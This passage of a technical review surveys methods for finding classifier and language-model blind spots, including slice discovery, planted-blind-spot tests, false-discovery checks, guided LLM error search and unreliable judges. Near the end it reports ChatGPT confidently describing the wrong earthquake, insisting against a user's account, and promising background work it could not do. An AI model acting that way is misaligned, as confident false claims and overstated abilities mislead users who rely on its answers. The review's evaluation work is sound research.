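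Two of the three researchers later worked with Han on the method that uses people's descriptions of the photographs instead of a second network.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery, which researchers have used to find the ECG cables and similar shortcuts in chest X-rays, starts from data that already has true labels. Every error is therefore known, and the task is to find what the errors have in common. A good slice is a group of inputs that the model does badly on and a person can describe, such as "X-rays without a chest drain".

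A searcher with a query budget, by contrast, has a pool full of inputs but almost no labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assume that the labelled examples come from the same source as the training data, while people searching for unknown unknowns usually worry that the pool is different. Someone could run slice discovery on the labels from a random audit, but if 3% of 300 answers are wrong, there are only nine errors to work with.

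Domino, a program by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first computes an embedding $z$ of each input with a network such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. For example, the embedding of a photograph of a dog in snow lies close to that of the phrase "a dog in snow".

Next, Domino divides the data into groups with a mixture model. It assumes that each group $j$ has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of classifier answers. It adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible, and scores each input by

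$$\sum_j p_j \cdot \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\cdot P_j(y_x)^{\gamma}\cdot P_j(M(x))^{\gamma}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the data in group $j$. The factor $\mathcal{N}$ is large if $z$ lies near the group's centre $\mu_j$, relative to the group's spread $\Sigma_j$. The last two factors are large if the true label and the classifier's answer are common in the group. A high $\gamma$ produces groups with one kind of error, such as dogs classified as cats, and a low $\gamma$ produces groups whose inputs look alike.

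Finally, Domino describes each group with a phrase. It subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the group's own average embedding, then searches a list of phrases for the closest match to the difference. For a group of white dogs, subtracting the average dog embedding would ideally leave something close to "white".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. A group could be weak because it was rare in the training data, because a misleading clue was correlated with the class, or because many of its training labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the right name for the group first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the group was weak. When the cause was a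 misleading clue, Domino's grouping did worse than simply sorting inputs by true label and classifier answer.

The main score in these tests is based only on a group's ten most typical members, so the rest could match the true group poorly. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which compares a newer method with Domino, also measures the share of the whole group that belongs to the true group.

### Tests with planted blind spots

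Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced a simpler program, PlaneSpot, and a test called SpotCheck. PlaneSpot takes all the images of one class and reduces the classifier's internal features for each image to two coordinates. It adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate, with an adjustable weight, and groups nearby points with a mixture model. It then ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group with 10 errors among 20 images (score 5) comes before a group with 20 errors among 200 (score 2).

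SpotCheck uses artificial images of coloured shapes, and the classifier has to decide whether an image contains a square. To plant a blind spot, Plumb and colleagues gave wrong labels to all the training images of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. Because they controlled everything that varied between images, they could verify that the classifier had no other blind spots. They could therefore count false discoveries as well as successes, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs.

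A blind spot counted as found if the groups with at least 80% of their images inside it together contained at least 80% of the blind spot's images. A second test on real photographs, with blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", used 50% for both thresholds.

| Program | Blind spots found, artificial images | Groups matching no blind spot, artificial images | Blind spots found, real photographs |
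|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four programs did much worse on the real photographs, even with the easier standard. The artificial test was also easier because the classifier was right on about 99% of images outside the blind spots and almost none inside them. The figures for false groups leave out cases where a program found no blind spot, which may make the weaker programs look better than they are.

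The programs found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had three than when it had one, often because they merged several into a single group. A user who received a group that mixed zebras with elephants would look for a common cause that doesn't exist. According to Plumb and colleagues, Domino's original tests used classifiers with only one planted blind spot each, so those tests would not have revealed this problem. Most of the programs also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots.

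### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group made up entirely of errors can mislead people, as in the earlier example of snowy photographs. Plumb and colleagues similarly warn that when a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a program might return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong.

Johnson and colleagues measured this in the experiment where 15 people described a model's weaknesses. They collected 180 descriptions and found enough new photographs to check 136. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. Descriptions were correct 35% of the time when people had seen random errors, 49% when they had seen PlaneSpot's groups and 73% when they had seen Domino's. Only the difference between Domino's groups and random errors was statistically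 significant.

The two programs ranked in the opposite order in the tests with planted blind spots. The model's errors here were natural, and Domino's embedding was trained on captions, so its groups may correspond better to things people can name. Even so, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were wrong 40% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let users check their ideas immediately, ideally by showing photographs that might contradict them. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar tool. If a user suspects that grass in the background makes a classifier answer "dog", they mark some patches of grass, and the tool measures how strongly grass is associated with each class and how much it contributes to the errors.

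### Patterns that arise by chance

Checking many groups can turn up false blind spots. If a user examines 100 groups that are unrelated to the errors and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about five groups will look like blind spots. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) points out that people who explore data interactively test many hypotheses without stating them, so they may not realise how many chances they have had to be wrong.

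Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) proposed a check called JANUS in *Measurement Under Selection*. An auditor lists yes/no properties of the test questions in advance, such as "the question is long", and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS compares the error rate of the discovery questions that have it with the error rate of those that don't. It then shuffles the yes/no values among the questions to make "decoys", which have the same group sizes but no real connection with the errors.

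If $L$ is the number of real properties and $K$ the number of decoys, and if $R$ real properties and $D$ decoys show a difference of at least $\tau$, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K) \cdot D}{\max(1, R)}.$$

Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. Chance alone would produce about $10 \times 12/200 = 0.6$ passes among the real properties, which is 10% of the six. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the holdout questions also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

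Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. They gave it a test with a built-in difficulty, in which it had to find codes in a set of tables. The model was wrong on 65% of questions that took three lookups to get from a project to its code, and on 7.5% of those that took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five were overlapping versions of this one weakness.

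It confirmed nothing on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public question sets. SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, still returned groups that looked alarming. In the 115-question sample, the model was wrong on 93% of questions with one combination of three properties, compared with 51% of all questions.

In a separate analysis of that sample, one of 34 properties was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the discovery set, but the difference was only 5 points in the holdout set. A difference of at least 36 points would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for a single property, but it is much less surprising when 34 properties are examined.

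JANUS's decoys added little. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, requires stronger evidence when more properties are tested. With the same 10% limit and holdout check, it confirmed exactly the same patterns as JANUS. In simulations based on the smaller sample but with no real patterns, JANUS reported at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate from about 8% to 4%.

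JANUS also misses most real patterns of moderate size. When errors were 10 percentage points more common in one group, it confirmed the pattern in less than 4% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 points in two of the three setups, and 46 in the other, for JANUS to confirm the pattern in 80% of simulations. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public question sets is therefore only weak evidence that the model had no blind spots there.

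*GH-ESD* (2025) instead checks whether errors become more common as inputs fit a description better. If a model really fails in snow, it should fail more often in a blizzard than in a light dusting. The method keeps a description only if the rank correlation between fit and error is at least 0.5 and statistically significant.

A searcher who pays for labels needs a check like this too, because the queries that led to a suspected blind spot can't also confirm it. Confirming a large blind spot can take fairly few labels. Suppose the usual error rate is 10%, and the searcher labels 20 new random inputs from the suspected group and accepts the blind spot if at least 6 are errors. A group with a true error rate of 40% would pass 87% of the time, and an ordinary group about 1% of the time. If the searcher checks ten ordinary groups this way, the chance that at least one passes is about 11%.

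## Searching language models for errors on a limited budget

The searches described so far use a fixed pool of inputs, and the classifier gives each input one answer and one confidence. A language model that answers in free text has no fixed pool. Its users can ask anything, so the searcher has to write questions as well as choose which ones to test. The model may also give different answers to the same question.

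*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls the chance that a prompt produces a bad answer its latent failure probability. If this is 10%, three tries will show no failure 73% of the time, so one good answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe in the way that one true label shows whether a classifier got a photograph right. The paper's method samples a few answers to every prompt, then uses the rest of the budget on prompts that haven't failed yet but look likely to. One try is usually enough to find a confident error, because the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

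Each answer also has to be labeled right or wrong. Searches with thousands of questions mostly use an automated oracle for this, such as a reference text, a program that computes the answer or another language model. These labels cost cents or less each, but the oracle can be wrong.

### Following errors through Wikipedia

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used Wikipedia as both the pool and the oracle. Their copy had 7.1 million articles and 28.8 million paragraphs. They call their search stochastic error ascent, or SEA, and it works in rounds:

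1. The program draws 40 paragraphs from Wikipedia's 13 main categories.
2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, which gives 25 questions per paragraph. The model under test answers without seeing the paragraph.
3. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
4. For each source error, the program looks up the 50 most similar paragraphs. It compares article summaries first, then the paragraphs inside the closest articles. It picks 40 of the results at random for the next round.
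5. The program records which source errors led to which later ones. It drops a source if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%.

Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions on 800 paragraphs, or about one paragraph in 36,000.

Song and colleagues tested eight models and compared SEA with two earlier methods. Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) uses a language model to invent test tasks from the model's own knowledge. AutoBencher builds a test from Wikipedia pages on given topics. With 2,000 questions each, the models got an average of 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's.

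The paper reports that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as ACD at 1/599 of the cost per error, but the two figures count SEA's errors in different units. The first compares SEA's failing paragraphs with ACD's failed tasks and averages the ratios for seven models. The total counts are 1,779 and 56, a ratio of about 32. The second uses a cost of $0.006 per SEA error, which matches the cost of a single wrong answer. Calculated from the paper's totals, a failing paragraph cost about $0.16, which is roughly 1/22 of the cost of an ACD failed task rather than 1/599.

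When Song and colleagues selected paragraphs by similarity, the share of wrong answers rose steeply and then levelled off, whereas with random paragraphs it barely rose over the 20 rounds. Language models' factual errors therefore cluster by topic, which a guided search relies on.

### Does similarity lead back to the same errors?

SEA has much the same weakness that led Bansal and Weld to reward coverage. Its stated goal is to maximize the average error rate over the chosen paragraphs, so a tenth failing paragraph about art exhibitions counts as much as the first one about medicine. It also has no counterpart to a bandit's bonus for uncertainty, so once it drops a source, it has no mechanism for going back to check whether the early results were bad luck.

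Song and colleagues print five randomly drawn GPT-4o errors, which give some idea of what the search found. Four are about art, and three of those concern where an artist's work was shown. In another test, the search started from random paragraphs instead of the 13 categories, and the main topics among the errors were baseball, American football, other sports, music, railway projects and Russian districts. Wikipedia has a great many pages of this kind, so the list partly reflects the pool being searched and probably doesn't reflect what people ask a chatbot.

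SEA spreads its search out by covering every category in the first round and by choosing 40 paragraphs at random, which prevents it from always taking the nearest ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set affects the results.

SEA counts any wrong choice, whether or not the model was sure of it. When Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o the five printed questions again in free form, it gave fluent, detailed and false answers. Asked about one photographer's series, it said the work was in the 2019 Whitney Biennial and added a paragraph on the exhibition's importance. These look like confident errors, but nobody measured the model's confidence. A searcher could do so with little extra work by counting an error only when the model picks the same wrong answer in every rephrasing of a question.

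### Starting from another model's ignorance

Someone searching a new model for errors could save queries by starting with facts that other models don't know. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking each question in both Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers to every question and called a fact unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right.

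The models failed on 67% to 93% of the facts. When one model failed on a fact, a model from another company also failed on it in 76% to 99% of cases. That is only 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall failure rate, because nearly all the facts were obscure. Using one model's failures to find another's would save less effort on questions that models usually get right.

A single answer was also enough to flag an unknown fact with 91% to 97% precision. Facts that a model partly knew took at least four answers to classify reliably. Aijaz and colleagues sampled one answer for every fact and sampled more only where the first suggested some knowledge, which cut computation by a factor of two to three for the most computationally demanding models.

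A fact that a language model lacks isn't necessarily an unknown unknown, because the model may respond that it doesn't know. Llama 3.1 did so for 51.5% of the facts it lacked when the question was in Arabic, but for only 5.0% in English. A search for confident errors in that model would therefore find more in English, even though the model lacked slightly fewer facts there.

### Broad search and narrow search

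SEA uses the errors it has found to decide where to search next, while *ProbeLLM* divides its budget between looking for new weaknesses and examining known ones. *ProbeLLM* starts with questions from an existing test that the model got wrong. A second language model, usually GPT-5.2, then writes new questions through either a broad or a narrow search. The broad search, called Macro, groups the questions asked so far, shows the second model one from each group and prompts it to choose a topic unlike any of them. In the narrow search, called Micro, the second model changes a name or detail in an earlier question. The second model can search the web and run Python code to establish the right answer.

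A bandit rule decides which search to use and which earlier question to build on. It applies the upper confidence bound, which Lakkaraju and colleagues' search is also based on, to the share of new questions that the model got wrong. An adjustable factor $\beta$ replaces the $\sqrt{2}$ in the standard bonus for uncertainty. Unlike a group of photographs, the variations that a language model can write on a question never run out, so the program limits how many new questions may branch from each earlier one.

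The stated utility is not the one that this rule pursues. If $n_k$ is the number of failures of type $k$, the utility is

$$U = \sum_k \min(n_k, m),$$

so each type of failure earns credit for at most $m$ examples. Suppose $m = 3$ and the broad search has found six failures in 15 tries, all of different types, while the narrow search has found 15 failures in 25 tries, all of one type. The broad search has earned six points and the narrow search three. With $\beta = 1$, however, the bandit rule scores the broad search at 0.90 and the narrow search at 0.98, so it chooses the narrow search again. The rule counts failures and ignores their types. Any preference for variety has to come from the instructions to the question writer and the limit on branching. The paper says that the utility is hard to optimise directly and that it only guided the design.

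After the search, the program groups the failures. It combines each question with a short description of what went wrong, so questions on different topics can share a group if the tested model made the same kind of mistake. A language model then names each group's pattern based on typical failures, failures at the group's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The program therefore uses correct answers, which the coverage-based utility ignores.

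On 100 new questions for each of five standard tests, the open model GPT-OSS-20B got 31% to 46% wrong, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% wrong. The paper also compared the number of groups among these failures with the number among failures on the original tests.

| Model | Groups in the original tests' failures (average size) | Groups in ProbeLLM's failures (average size) |
|---|---|---|
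| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

For the first two models, the groups contain about the same number of failures in total, so the extra groups don't come from finding more errors. The extra groups may not all be separate weaknesses, because the grouping program looks for dense clumps of similar failures, and the narrow search creates such clumps by writing variations on one question. Between 32% and 50% of the failures fitted no group, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier methods.

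The number of groups also depends on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.2 wrote questions to test itself, it got 29% of them wrong, and the failures formed five groups. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, GPT-5.2 got 32% wrong, and the failures formed ten groups. A model may be poor at writing questions that expose its own weaknesses. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, GPT-5.2's error rate rose to 46%. The paper takes such results as a sign that better writers expose more failures, but Llama 3.3 is the weakest of the three models. A simpler explanation is that it wrote more questions with wrong reference answers.

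ProbeLLM, like SEA, counts any error. Its program never asks how sure the model was.

### When the oracle is wrong

Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers they checked in *ProbeLLM* to be correct. If GPT-5.2 was marked wrong every time the reference answer was wrong, those cases would account for 6.4 percentage points of its 29% error rate, or more than a fifth of its apparent errors. This share would be larger for a model with a lower error rate.

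In SEA, five students checked 1,000 questions against the source paragraphs and passed every one, but this is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. When Song and colleagues repeated 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, this time including the source text, it still got only 28.6% right, although it had written the reference answers from the same text. They conclude that GPT-4o keeps relying on what it learned in training. Some of the questions or answers may also have been faulty in ways the students missed.

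A language model used as the oracle to judge free text can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If this judge checked 1,000 answers, of which 100 were wrong, it would flag about 66 of the wrong answers and 146 of the right ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

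Even a much better judge has this problem when real failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report from the education company MagicSchool, warns that a false alarm rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than real failures. With 20 failures among 10,000 answers, a judge that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces five false alarms for every real failure. MagicSchool's remedy is to have a panel of judges read each answer in turn, stopping as soon as one passes it. This works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that nine leading models together are worth only about two independent votes.

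A guided search can make the oracle's mistakes more harmful. If GPT-4o misreads a certain kind of sports table when it writes the reference answers, SEA will record correct answers as errors and look for more paragraphs like those, so its results will mix GPT-4o's mistakes with the tested model's. A random sample also contains such mistakes, but the sampling doesn't favor them.

People can correct an estimated failure rate by checking a small sample themselves. If a judge catches a share $a$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $b$ of good answers, and it flags a share $r$ of all answers, the true failure rate is

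$$\theta = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

If a judge flags 90% of failures ($a = 0.90$), 5% of other answers ($b = 0.05$) and 12% of answers overall, the estimated failure rate is about 8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds on this idea by combining a small set of expert labels with a much larger set of judge labels. Both sets must be random samples from the same source, so the method can't correct the results of a guided search. It also doesn't identify which flagged answers are real failures.

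### Variety among failures

Several searches from 2026 report variety as well as the failure rate. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one model to write questions about photographs that another model would get wrong. A third model judged whether each question was valid and whether the answer was correct. For a valid question with a wrong answer, the writer's reward was proportional to

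$$\big(1 - \text{similarity to the nearest earlier failure on this photograph}\big) + \frac{1}{1 + \text{earlier uses of the same opening words}}.$$

An invalid question earned a penalty. The second term discourages the writer from asking "How many ...?" over and over.

The experiments with different rewards show what variety costs. The tested model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered questions about 1,000 everyday photographs.

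| Reward for variety | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66.7% | 108 |
| different meaning | 56.5% | 118 |
| different meaning and opening words | 47.6% | 126 |

Without a reward for variety, the writer kept using a few question templates that worked well. With both rewards, its failure rate was 19 percentage points lower, but it tested 18 more skills. It still beat the best method without this kind of training, which had a failure rate of 39.9% and tested 107 skills.

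Jain and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the final scores to check that the writer hadn't just learned to fool the judge. People agreed with Gemini on 75% of the answers they checked, so many of the judgements are doubtful, though Jain and colleagues report that their human study supports the higher failure rate.

Both the first term of this reward and the coverage-based utility use the similarity to the nearest known error, but they reward nearly opposite things. The coverage-based utility credits an error for having many inputs in the pool close to it, while this term credits an error for being far from earlier failures. A bizarre question that nobody would ask therefore scores well on novelty and badly on coverage. Part of the novelty comes from making questions more elaborate, such as one about the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west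 of a stop sign.

*STELLAR* (2026), which tests a car's navigation assistant and checks chatbots for safety problems, measures variety by the share of failure groups in which a search finds at least one example. Its search covered up to 98% of the groups for GPT-5-Chat, one of the stronger models. The groups include only failures that some search has already found, so a high score doesn't mean that few weaknesses remain. In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), random sampling often found varied failures, but it found fewer than the versions of STELLAR that rewarded variety, and the original STELLAR found the most.

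*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* tests customer-service agents by branching off midway through saved conversations. Each branch uses whichever of three candidate user replies is least like the original. On a set of airline tasks, two full conversations and four branches per task exposed failures on 43 tasks, while six full conversations per task exposed failures on 40 and used slightly more tokens. Across three types of business, the method found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens, compared with 13.6 for full conversations, but it exposed failures on only three more tasks (81 versus 78).

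These studies use "coverage" and "diversity" to mean variety among failures, questions or test tasks. They count any failure, confident or not, and none weights a failure by how many real users would run into it. Bansal and Weld tried to approximate this with a pool of the user's own inputs.

### Questions on which models disagree

A model that always gives the same wrong answer looks certain, but other models may answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used this to look for confident errors specifically. They compare the meanings of several answers to a question, with a similarity of 1 for identical meanings. A model's self-uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. Its disagreement with other models is

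$$\text{similarity among its own answers} - \text{similarity to the other models' answers}.$$

If a model names the same wrong museum every time, its self-uncertainty is 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to its answer, the disagreement is 0.6. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models.

The main experiments used five language models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization. In the 5% of cases where a model was most consistent, disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is the most direct evidence that the method exposes confident errors.

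Most of the other results are for the sum of disagreement and self-uncertainty, and cover all answers, including doubtful ones. To keep the number of answers equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% is chance. On a set of short factual questions, using five models raised this from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old.

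Disagreement between models works best as a sign of error when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, so disagreement between them is little evidence of an error. Disagreement also raises false alarms when one model has learned something that the others haven't. Hamidieh told MIT's news service that taking models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of choosing them (MIT EECS, *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*).

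The method fails when the models share a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, discarding the most uncertain fifth of answers left accuracy at 73% with the combined score and 75% with self-uncertainty alone. The combined score did better on HotpotQA, which requires using facts from several documents, with 69% against 66%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA result to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could also explain it.

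Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The shared gaps in knowledge that Aijaz and colleagues found are less of an obstacle, because two models that lack the same fact may still give different answers.

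A searcher could use disagreement to choose which questions people label. The pool would contain only questions that the model answers consistently, and people would check those with the most disagreement first. Dong and colleagues searched similarly, querying photographs on which a second network disagreed with the classifier. This approach finds errors with few labels, but it doesn't reward variety, so a searcher who wanted varied errors would have to add a reward for it.

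### Signs of trouble in real conversations

All the searches above depend on someone choosing the questions, by picking a test, a set of photographs or an encyclopedia. The OpenAI study *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) instead looked for failures in ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Language models acting as judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause this, and grouped the problems they found by theme.

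Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, then insisted several times that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. This is a clear unknown unknown, and the user's objections exposed it. In other examples, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and ended eight replies in a row with the same offer. The method therefore counts any misbehaviour that the judges recognise, not only factual errors.

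Sheahan also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 detected problems better than the older o3, which did better than o1, and its severity ratings came closer to the experts'. Problems were more common in the test set than in normal use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of reports in practice.

A doubled rate helps reviewers find examples, but they will miss most problems if they look only where the rate is higher. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the worsening conversations will find 40 violations, compared with 20 in the same number of other conversations. But the worsening conversations contain only 18% of all violations. The study doesn't give the actual rates.

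Confident errors may be especially common in conversations where the user never gets annoyed. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to be annoyed until it causes trouble, and by then the conversation may be over. The judges found some problems that users didn't seem to have noticed, but only in conversations where something had already upset the user.
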